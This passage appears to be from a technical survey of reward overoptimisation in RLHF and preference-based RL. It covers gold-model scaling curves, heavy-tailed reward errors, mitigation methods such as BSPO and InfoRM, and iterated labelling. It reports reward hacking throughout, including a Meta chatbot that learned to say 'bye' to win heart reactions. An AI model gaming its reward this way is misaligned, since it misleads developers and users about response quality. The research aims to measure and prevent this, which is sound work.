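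| Task | Zero reward | Reversed true reward | PT | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 57.5 | 4.6 | 16.7 | 59.1 |
| Push over a wall | 81.9 | 17.6 | 74.8 | 102.2 |
| Football | 33.3 | 44.0 | 51.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweeping | 29.0 | 24.9 | 8.0 | 78.5 |

On three of the four tasks, training on PT's learned reward produced a worse policy than training on a reward of zero. With zero reward, an offline algorithm has little basis for ranking one recorded action above another, so it mostly imitates the data. A poor learned reward pushes it towards the wrong recorded actions.

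This makes a zero reward a useful baseline for offline experiments, because a method can beat other preference-learning methods and still improve little on imitation. On the first pushing task, OPRIDE's score was more than three times PT's but less than 2 points above the score with a zero reward. The reversed reward is also a useful check. On the football task it did almost as well as OPRIDE, so a good score there is weak evidence that the learned reward was right.

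## Language models: choosing and training responses with a learned reward

A developer can use a reward model to improve a chatbot's answers without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Any overestimation here comes from the scores and from choosing the highest.

### Why the winner's score is too high

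Suppose ten responses are equally good, and each score is the true reward plus an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. The highest score then exceeds the true reward by about 1.5 standard deviations of the error on average. A critic that takes the maximum of noisy estimates overestimates for the same reason.

| Number of responses | Average excess in the winner's score, in standard deviations of the error |
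|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

All the responses here are equally good, so choosing among them does no harm. But the highest-scoring of 100 appears to be 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical response. Scoring it again with a second reward model would remove this overestimate if the two models' errors were independent. Models fitted to the same labels share some of their errors, so in practice a second score removes only part of it.

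If the responses differ in quality, part of the winner's lead over the average is real. For independent, normally distributed true rewards and errors, Gao and colleagues show that the real share is

$$\frac{\text{variance of true reward}}{\text{variance of true reward} + \text{variance of error}}$$

If true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and errors have a standard deviation of 2, a fifth of the selected response's lead over the average score comes from higher true reward. The highest-scoring of 100 responses then scores 5.6 above average, while its true reward is 1.1 above average. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, these figures are 7.2 and 1.4. The overestimate grows from 4.5 to 5.8, but the true reward still rises, so noise of this kind can't explain why stronger selection sometimes makes responses worse.

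### The gold-model experiments

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this decline carefully. Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. For each pair of responses to a prompt, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They produced 100,000 labels this way, kept a tenth for testing, and fitted reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to the rest. They then optimised a language model's responses against each fitted reward model, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

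One prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter reward model, the response with the highest learned reward out of ten was "A sponge", which had a learned reward of 0.23 and a true reward of 0.48. Out of 100 responses, the highest-scoring was a description of a tornado, with a learned reward of 0.90 and a true reward of −0.34. It still scored highest out of 1,000. Out of 30,000, the highest-scoring was an answer about potholes, with a learned reward of 0.95 and a true reward of 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the trend becomes clear only in averages over many prompts.

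The averages follow two simple curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The average true reward, measured from the initial policy's, is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for best-of-n, and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. The coefficient α governs the early gain and β governs how quickly it fades. Each method has its own values, which also depend on the reward model. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

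For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Here is an invented case with α = 1 and β = 0.3.

| n | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The true reward peaks near n = 43. A developer who draws 256 responses does 16 times as much work as one who draws 16, and ends up with a slightly worse answer. In general, the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

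For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its height is β times that distance. The same two coefficients would put the peak at a KL divergence of about 106, but the fitted coefficients differ between the methods, so this doesn't mean that reinforcement learning is safer. In the experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve responses and to overoptimise. Best-of-n only chooses among responses from the initial policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Compared at equal learned reward, the two methods' results looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak in true reward.

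### Bigger reward models, more labels

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their true reward peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. The gain came from new comparisons rather than longer training. Averaged over model sizes, the loss on unseen labels was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000.

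Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one didn't exploit the reward model any faster. It began with better responses and gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between learned and true reward was almost the same. Because they compared only two sizes, this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

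Gao and colleagues attribute the decline to optimisation producing responses unlike those in the training data, such as unusually long ones. The spinning Reacher arm was the same kind of failure. The explanation is plausible, but the fitted curves alone can't confirm it. The curves also don't measure any gap between the gold model and human judgements, because the experiments treat the gold model's scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the policies they tested could not do.

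### What a KL penalty limits

A KL penalty like InstructGPT's, with a weight of b, penalizes a policy for often giving responses that are rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives some type of response once in a million times, a policy that gives it half the time has a KL divergence of at least 6.2 from the reference. At b = 1, this change increases the training objective only if it raises the average learned reward by more than 6.2.

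The penalty limits good changes to the policy as well as bad ones. Suppose the reference policy gives concise answers half the time and padded ones the other half. Concise answers are better, but the reward model scores padded ones 1 point higher. With a penalty weight of b = 1, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward pads 73% of its answers, and with b = 10 it pads 52%. No weight brings the share below the original 50%, and a stronger penalty would hold back a real improvement just as much.

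When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to that point, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early. It also raised the learned reward at each distance without raising the true reward, so it increased the overestimation. They note that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Coste and colleagues found a small penalty useful in their ensemble experiments, which is compatible with this result because stopping early can also prevent overoptimisation.

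### Rare responses with enormous scores

A policy can occasionally use a very rare response while incurring only a small KL penalty. This becomes a problem if the learned reward for that response is enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Otherwise it is light-tailed.

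Their proof takes all responses that score above some cut-off t and raises their total probability to c/t, where c is the desired gain. Each scores at least t, so together they contribute at least c to the average learned reward. The table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, where a response from the reference scores above x with probability 1/x³, with a light tail, where that probability is e^(−x).

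| Cut-off score | Share of responses raised above it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, a policy that gains about 10 has a KL divergence of about 10, however high the cut-off. With the heavy tail, the KL divergence for the same gain shrinks towards zero as the cut-off rises, so no finite penalty weight rules out the exploit. Even at b = 1,000, the penalty for the policy in the last row would be only 0.3.

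If true rewards are light-tailed, such a small KL divergence leaves their average almost unchanged, even though the learned reward can rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They prove a similar result for selecting responses that score above a threshold, which resembles best-of-n with a very large n. If the errors are independent of the true rewards and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the selected responses' true reward back to the average for all responses.

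This argument concerns which policies exist, and training may not find them. In the last row, the reference policy would produce a qualifying response once in 10¹⁸ attempts. A policy learns from responses it samples, so it would almost certainly never encounter one unless training first moved it towards similar responses. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how training proceeds, but they still think the failure is likely when developers adjust the penalty to hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, which is a common practice. They reason that once the learned reward is very large, a policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary responses good.

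A bounded reward also prevents this failure, but the bound can introduce another error if the true reward has extreme values. For example, an agent that trades shares would have no more reason to avoid a huge loss than a moderate one if both received the same reward.

Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested mostly looked light-tailed. They scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chatbot with Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. Scores for random strings of tokens (words and word fragments) were less clearly light-tailed. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of responses would add less than 0.03 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so others could still have extreme scores.

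Light tails don't guarantee a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward is unbounded. They think that independence fails in practice, and that this explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall.

They give an example in which the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses within 1 of the average, and is zero for all others. It averages zero at every level of quality. But very high scores nearly always come from mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting for them can't find the truly excellent ones. (The paper states that the selected responses' average true reward approaches 0. Under these assumptions it should approach 1, the top of the mediocre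 range, which still supports the argument.)

### Keeping to responses that the reward model knows

A KL penalty measures distance from the initial policy, but the reward model may be reliable on some responses far from that policy and unreliable on others close to it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), which instead discourages responses that are unlike the reward model's training data.

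BSPO trains the reward model both to score whole responses and to predict the next token in the responses it was fitted to. If the predicted probability of a token is below one in 10,000, BSPO treats the token as unsupported by the data and sets the critic's target after it to −15, which should be lower than the value of any normal response. After a supported token, the target is the usual one. The policy therefore learns to avoid unsupported tokens, and BSPO does not change the rewards of fully supported responses.

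BSPO's approach resembles STAR's cautious critic, which learns only from actions in the stored experience. But that experience can include steps that the reward model overrates because no labelled comparison resembles them. BSPO defines familiarity by the reward model's training data, so it targets reward error more directly.

Dai and colleagues tested whether unsupported tokens signal unreliable rewards by comparing responses that a policy produced during ordinary training with the initial policy's responses to the same prompts. The learned reward agreed with a gold model about which response was better in 75.9% of pairs when the trained policy's response was fully supported, but in only 58.1% when it contained any unsupported token. The corresponding rates in two more runs were 71.6% and 62.3%, and 74.8% and 59.0%. Some of this difference may come from optimisation rather than unfamiliarity,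 since unsupported responses became more common late in training, when the policy had already had time to exploit the reward model.

In the main experiments, the researchers used a gold model with 8 billion parameters to relabel 30,000 pairs, then trained reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters on them. They used the learned rewards to train Alpaca, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. BSPO reached the highest true reward with each reward model, while most of the other methods, including ensembles, overoptimised. BSPO's true reward also kept rising at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had already begun to get worse.

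Another test used GPT-4o instead of the gold model to judge responses, as a substitute for human judges. The table shows how often each trained chatbot beat the original Alpaca. The ordinary method is PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Gao and colleagues also used.

| Method | Win rate after 79 steps | Win rate after 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with an ensemble's lowest score | 53.2% | 51.8% |
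| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The learned reward rose throughout for all three methods, so PPO's decline is an example of overoptimisation, as measured by a judge that had no part in training the reward model. Dai and colleagues also trained Alpaca with DPO, which fits no separate reward model. The DPO model beat the original in 66% of comparisons but beat BSPO in only 26%.

Thresholds from one in 10,000 to one in a million worked well. Improvement was slower at one in 1,000, which rules out sensible words, and at one in 10 million, which lets unfamiliar ones through.

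BSPO's theory guarantees that the policy improves until it is the best one within the supported region according to the learned reward. But the reward model was still wrong on about a quarter of the supported pairs, and BSPO doesn't correct those mistakes. A response can also be unfamiliar as a whole even if every token plausibly continues the text before it. Dai and colleagues also point out that when a prompt is unlike any in the reward model's data, the reward may be unreliable for every response.

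### Removing what the preferences don't need

BSPO restricts the policy but doesn't try to change what the reward model has learned to reward. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to change this in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their reward model, InfoRM, turns a response into a list of numbers with random noise added, then calculates the reward from that list. Its loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on how much information the list contains about the response. Researchers call this an information bottleneck. Details that don't help predict preferences raise the penalty without lowering the Bradley–Terry loss, so training tends to discard them.

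The lists can also help detect responses that exploit the reward. Miao and colleagues plotted them for responses from chatbots before and after reward training, and had GPT-4 mark the responses that appeared to exploit the reward. For all four language models they tested, the marked responses lay far from the initial chatbot's responses, while most other responses from the trained chatbot stayed close.

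They measure this distance with a formula that allows for how much each feature normally varies. If s is a response's list of features, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the initial chatbot's lists, the distance is

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response that differs from the mean only by 1 on the first feature is at a distance of 1, while one that differs only by 1 on the second is at a distance of 10. During training, the method subtracts γD(s) from the learned reward, where D(s) is the response's distance and γ sets the strength of the penalty. A developer can also track the share of responses with distances so large that they would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and stop training when that share rises.

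Miao and colleagues state that their penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimism. The connection is easiest to see when the reward is a weighted sum of the features with uncertain weights. Among all sets of weights that change the initial chatbot's scores by a standard deviation of at most γ, the lowest reward for a response, measured relative to the average response, is the fitted reward minus γD(s). So the penalty gives each response its worst-case score among reward functions that nearly agree on familiar responses.

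Pessimism usually considers reward functions that nearly agree with the preference labels, but this method takes its covariance from the initial chatbot's responses. It therefore gives a response a large penalty if the initial chatbot rarely wrote anything like it, even if people have compared similar responses many times. The method shares this weakness with the KL penalty, although it measures distance in features that matter for preferences and ignores differences in wording that don't affect them.

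The table shows how GPT-4 judged a Llama 2 chatbot trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty against the same chatbot trained in other ways. The prompts come from two Anthropic datasets, one about being helpful and the other about avoiding harm.

| Opponent | Helpful: win / tie / lose (%) | Harmless: win / tie / lose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 59.8 / 29.3 / 10.9 | 65.8 / 27.8 / 6.4 |
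| Standard reward model with KL penalty | 66.3 / 24.1 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 41.1 / 16.1 |
| Lowest score in an ensemble | 45.5 / 37.8 / 16.7 | 51.3 / 33.8 / 14.9 |
| InfoRM alone | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 |
| InfoRM with KL penalty | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |

On helpfulness, adding the distance penalty to InfoRM improves results only a little, so most of the gain comes from the reward model. On harmlessness, the penalty clearly helps. With a Qwen chatbot, InfoRM alone won 29.7% of harmlessness comparisons and lost 37.8% against the older approach, a standard reward model with a KL penalty. With the distance penalty added, InfoRM won more often than it lost.

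GPT-4 labeled the exploitative responses and judged the contests, so a flaw that GPT-4 consistently misses would affect both kinds of evidence. The win rates measure how often GPT-4 preferred each chatbot, not how much either reward model overrated its responses.

### A chatbot that said goodbye too often

Chatbot users can supply preference data without comparing responses. In Meta's chatbot, users can mark a response with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict these hearts and then used the model's predictions to train the chatbot.

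Users give a heart to only about one response in 1,000. The researchers assembled a million examples, including 100,000 with hearts, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict which responses would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. Hearts also had some connection to lasting satisfaction, since people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

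The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. They weighted the helpfulness reward at 0.7 and the safety reward at 0.3 in all three, but varied the weight on predicted hearts. During training, each version repeatedly generated four responses to a prompt and learned from the best one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

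| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Responses containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The 28% increase is well beyond chance, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 37%. The interval for the smaller increase is about 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow because they treat every prompt as independent, even though one user can send many prompts.

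Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, so a chatbot trained on hearts learned to say goodbye even when users weren't leaving. When a user typed gibberish, the most heavily optimised version said "bye" repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

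The reward model predicted hearts well, and the actual number of hearts rose. But hearts were meant to indicate user satisfaction, and the model overrated goodbyes as a sign of it. People may have given hearts because a conversation had gone well and was ending, in which case an early "bye" would not mean the user was satisfied. Han and colleagues didn't measure how much of the rise came from goodbyes, and they report that the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, so the effects of goodbyes and tone have not been separated.

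The KL penalty was unlikely to prevent this, because the original chatbot already said "bye" fairly often, and raising the share from 0.72% to 2.8% requires a KL divergence of only about 0.017. BSPO probably wouldn't have prevented it either, because the word is well supported in the data. InfoRM's bottleneck would probably keep the feature, since it does predict hearts. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would contain the same pattern.

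Lowering the weight on hearts to 0.1 removed the repetitive goodbyes, although "bye" still appeared almost three times as often as before. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. That would still permit a goodbye at the end of a conversation, but answering a question with "bye" would get no reward for predicted hearts.

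## Collecting new labels as the policy changes

Suppose hopping, spinning and somersaulting all have the same true reward for Hopper, but the reward model scores a hop at 0, a spin at +1 and a somersault at −1. The policy starts to spin, so new clips show spins, and labellers who compare them with hops choose the spin only half the time. Retraining the reward model on these labels lowers the spin's score towards 0. But the policy avoids somersaults, so no new clips show them, and their score stays at −1.

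New labels therefore tend to correct overrated behaviour and miss underrated behaviour. The somersault's error does no harm here, because a somersault is no better than a hop. If a somersault were really worth 4, the robot would keep missing that reward, and the new clips would not show the loss. If labelling stops before the robot starts to spin, the spin's error also remains.

### Comparisons need an alternative

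A label comparing two spins gives little information about how either compares with hopping, as with the flops earlier. Training the reward model also requires comparisons between spins and other behaviors.

The number of these pairs depends on where the clips come from. Suppose the reference policy spins half the time and hops half the time, and the reward model overrates spinning by 1. The table shows how often the best policy under a KL penalty of weight b spins, and what share of the new pairs compare a spin with a hop.

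| Penalty weight b | Policy spins | Spin against hop, both clips from the policy | Spin against hop, one clip from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 39% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 1.3% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.009% | 50% |

With a weak penalty, 1,000 labels on the policy's own clips would probably include no useful comparisons. Yet the textbook version of the loop, described in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), draws both responses from the current policy. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) criticises this sampling as passive, because any variety must come from the policy's own randomness.

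Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, instead pair each response with one from a reference policy. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, pair it with one from the previous version of the policy. The second method works while the two versions differ, but once both have learned to spin, the labeller is again comparing one spin with another.

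### Recent clips or uncertain ones?

Many methods collect labels for the pairs of clips on which several reward models disagree most. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this wastes labels. In a simple navigation task, they found that the chosen clips mostly showed places the current policy no longer visited. Labels on those clips may improve the reward model overall but do little to improve the policy.

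The QPA method picks pairs at random from recent trajectories, usually the last ten. It also draws half of the critic's training data from recent experience, and cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs with the same label. This may add some wrong labels, because a short extract can show the worse part of the better clip. On six simulated walking and standing tasks, QPA clearly outperformed PEBBLE and SURF with the same number of labels. Taking 20% or 50% of the pairs from all stored experience made QPA perform worse.

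This advantage doesn't carry over to every task. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on six robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. Their method samples pairs from all stored experience, keeps those with the most arm movement, and then picks the pairs whose directions of movement differ most. The table shows success rates after a million steps.

| Task | PEBBLE | QPA | PEBBLE with SENIOR |
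|---|---|---|---|
| Door lock | 82% | 90% | 92% |
| Window close | 60% | 26% | 98% |
| Handle press | 42% | 80% | 94% |
| Window open | 20% | 36% | 68% |
| Door open | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Door unlock | 52% | 28% | 84% |
| Average | 53% | 53% | 86% |

QPA greatly improved results on one task but made them much worse on two others. SENIOR did best throughout, but it also adds an exploration bonus to the reward, so the table doesn't show how much its choice of pairs contributed.

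Recent clips are a good place to look for overestimation, because training pushes the policy toward behaviour that the reward model overrates. Selecting pairs by how much several reward models disagree misses any error the models share, such as all of them giving a spin a 95% chance of beating a hop when the true chance is 50%. A baseline in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) pools trajectories from the current policy and a safe reference policy, so the two can be usefully compared. But it labels only the pairs with the most disagreement, so it would still miss a shared error. Reserving a few labels for random pairs of current and reference behaviour would help guard against this.

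### When to label, and what to update afterwards

With a fixed budget, labels used early go to behaviour that the policy will soon abandon, but saving them for later means training the policy on a poor reward in the meantime. On some four-legged robot tasks, Hu and colleagues found that QPA at first learned faster than an agent trained on the true reward, then stopped improving after the labels ran out. When they used more labels and continued labelling throughout training, QPA again often learned faster than the agent with the true reward, and on one running task it also finished with a higher score. Because they changed both the number of labels and the schedule, we can't tell whether spreading the original budget over a longer period would have been enough. It still makes sense to save some labels for the end, since nobody will correct an overrated behaviour that first appears after the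 last labelling session.

After each labeling session, the developer can continue training the existing reward model or refit it from scratch. Refitting may reduce primacy bias, but the labels that were favorable by chance remain in the training data.

Rewards stored in the replay buffer also need updating when the reward model changes. Suppose the reward model has corrected a spin's reward from +1 to 0, but 90% of the spins in the buffer still carry the old reward. A critic trained on this mixture learns an average of 0.9, so the policy keeps spinning. PEBBLE avoids this by relabelling, which means replacing the old rewards with the new reward model's outputs. This requires no new preference labels or extra robot time, although the critic still needs further training to learn the new rewards. PPO discards its experience after each update, so it doesn't need relabelling.

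### Four rounds with a chatbot

Developers of language models call this loop iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether it prevents overoptimisation, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labellers. In each of four rounds, the latest chatbot wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers fitted a 70-million-parameter reward model, starting from the same base model each time. They then trained a 410-million-parameter chatbot on its scores for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty. Most results cover eight runs.

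In the first round, true reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, true reward stayed positive even at high divergences if the chatbot restarted from its initial version each round. The gap between learned and true reward narrowed from round to round, but most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round with every option the researchers tried.

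The researchers tried three ways of using the labels: keeping all of them, keeping only the latest 1,000, and drawing 1,000 evenly from all rounds. Keeping all of them worked best but took more compute, since one pass per round covers 10,000 labels over the four rounds instead of 4,000. Some of the benefit may come from having more data. Gao and colleagues found that reward models did little better than guessing with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and here the first round had only 1,000.

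The version that kept only the latest labels gives the clearest evidence that fresh comparisons help. Its reward model had 1,000 labels in every round and its chatbot always restarted from the same point, yet the results were much better in the fourth round than in the first. The improvement must therefore have come from labelling newer responses, although this version had only four runs. Wolf and colleagues didn't compare four rounds of 1,000 labels with one round of 4,000, so the study doesn't show whether it is better to split a fixed number of labels across rounds.

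They also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, averaging their weights or taking the lowest score. With the small reward models, none of these clearly beat using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the results from keeping all the labels, though running an ensemble takes more compute.

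The choice of starting policy involved the biggest trade-off. Restarting from the initial chatbot was the most reliable option, but it throws away good changes along with bad ones and limits how far the chatbot can improve. Continuing from the latest chatbot did worst. After it overoptimised again in the second round, its average true reward never rose above zero. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in its responses, which would also leave labellers with fewer informative comparisons. Starting from a mixture of the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement on average but did not recover the most badly overoptimised runs.

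The researchers worried that averages might hide errors in the highest scores, so they also compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. Late in every round, the distributions moved apart again. This test is useful but incomplete because it ignores which response received which score, so a reward model could swap the scores of good and bad responses and still pass.

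### When retraining keeps the error

Gauthier and colleagues describe a case in which collecting new data doesn't help. They call it alignment collapse: the policy exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting behaviour reinforces them. In a task with ten-dimensional actions, they used a small neural network as the reward model. Each round, they added five new actions labelled with their true rewards and trained the network on the latest 50. The policy first approached the best action, then drifted away even though the labels contained no errors. Collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger one could improve the results substantially.

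Their remedy accounts for how the next round of training will change the reward model. The simplest version adds a correction to each response's learned reward, proportional to the true reward minus the learned one. This lowers the scores of overrated responses and raises those of underrated ones. The true reward is normally unknown, so a practical version uses how the latest retraining changed the reward gap between a response and a reference response. If the gap shrank, the method lowers the response's score further.

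The researchers tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter Llama chatbot, with another Llama model providing the labels. A separate language model compared the trained chatbots' answers to 817 questions. The version that used the labeller's own preferences beat ordinary retraining 440 times and lost 256 times. The practical version won 242 times, lost 201 times and tied 374 times, a win rate of only 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win. If labellers share a bias, either version would steer the policy towards what they overrate, because the correction follows their labels.

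These results are compatible with the more encouraging ones from Wolf and colleagues, whose most reliable setup kept every label and restarted both the reward model and the chatbot each round. Gauthier and colleagues instead continued training both.

### Reweighting old labels

When new labels are too expensive, a developer can give more weight to old ones that resemble the policy's current responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, multiply the loss on each labelled pair by

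$$w = \frac{\pi(A)\,\pi(B)}{\pi_1(A)\,\pi_1(B)}$$

where π is the current policy and π₁ is the initial one, which wrote the labelled responses. If training has made A three times as likely and B half as likely, the pair's weight is 1.5. With enough data, the reward model converges to the best fit its network can achieve on the current policy's responses.

Each stage of OCRM trains the policy on 100,000 samples, then refits the reward model with new weights. OCRM also resets the function that predicts returns and measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the initial one. The table shows how often each chatbot's responses beat the datasets' reference responses, according to a gold model.

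| Task and language model | DPO | PPO | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and each of the others comes from a single run. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the researchers used GRPO, a related algorithm, instead of PPO. In another test, GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, and the win rate was 57.0% with PPO and 70.4% with OCRM.

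It is less clear that the reweighting caused the improvement. In a single-run comparison, PPO had a win rate of 59.6%, and resetting the return predictor raised it only to 60.0%. Changing the reference for the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three, so most of the gain came from the new KL reference.

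The language-model experiments also used very mild weights. Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014, because the full weights make the fit unstable. Suppose the initial policy pads 0.1% of its answers and the current one pads half. Among 10,000 labelled pairs, only about 20 compare a padded answer with an ordinary one, but with full weights those 20 should count for half of the total. A few chance wins for padded answers could then inflate the reward for padding again.

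Reweighting also can't change the gap that best fits a pair taken alone. It helps only when the reward model has to compromise between pairs, for example because its network is too small. In the researchers' two-dimensional demonstration, the reward model had to compromise because it had only four hidden units. With full weights, the policy came close to the best possible one in three stages.

To calculate the weights, the developer has to know how likely the initial policy was to produce each labelled response. The developer therefore can't reweight comparisons between responses written by people, or by another company's chatbot if the company doesn't share its probabilities. Reweighting also can't help if the labelled data contain no responses like the ones the policy now gives.

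### Overrating behaviour on purpose

None of this gets the robot to try a somersault. Some methods therefore do the opposite of pessimism and add a bonus to the reward for behaviour that the labels give little information about.

Wu and colleagues set the bonus according to how much the reward functions that fit past labels could still disagree about a new comparison. For two candidate functions, let Δ be the difference between the gaps they give to the new pair, and Δᵢ the same difference for labelled pair i. The uncertainty is the largest value, over all such candidates, of

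$$\frac{|\Delta|}{\sqrt{\xi + \sum_i \Delta_i^2}}$$

where ξ is a small positive constant. If we take ξ to be 1 for simplicity, two functions that differ by 1 on the new pair and agree on every labelled one give an uncertainty of 1. After labels on 99 pairs like the new one, the same two functions give 0.1. The bonus therefore fades as people label the behaviour.

Their analysis also explains why erring on the high side can help. With a KL penalty of weight b, if the learned reward R̂ is nowhere below the true reward R, the policy's shortfall from the best achievable objective is at most

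$$\frac{1}{b}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[(\hat{R} - R)^2\right]$$

The average is over the policy's own responses, which new labels can check. The guarantee fails without the condition. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, b is 1, the true rewards are 0 and 10, and the learned rewards are 0 and −10. The policy almost never gives the better answer, so the average squared error on its responses is 0.018, but its shortfall is about 10. Adding a constant to every learned reward would satisfy the condition but would also increase the error on the policy's responses.

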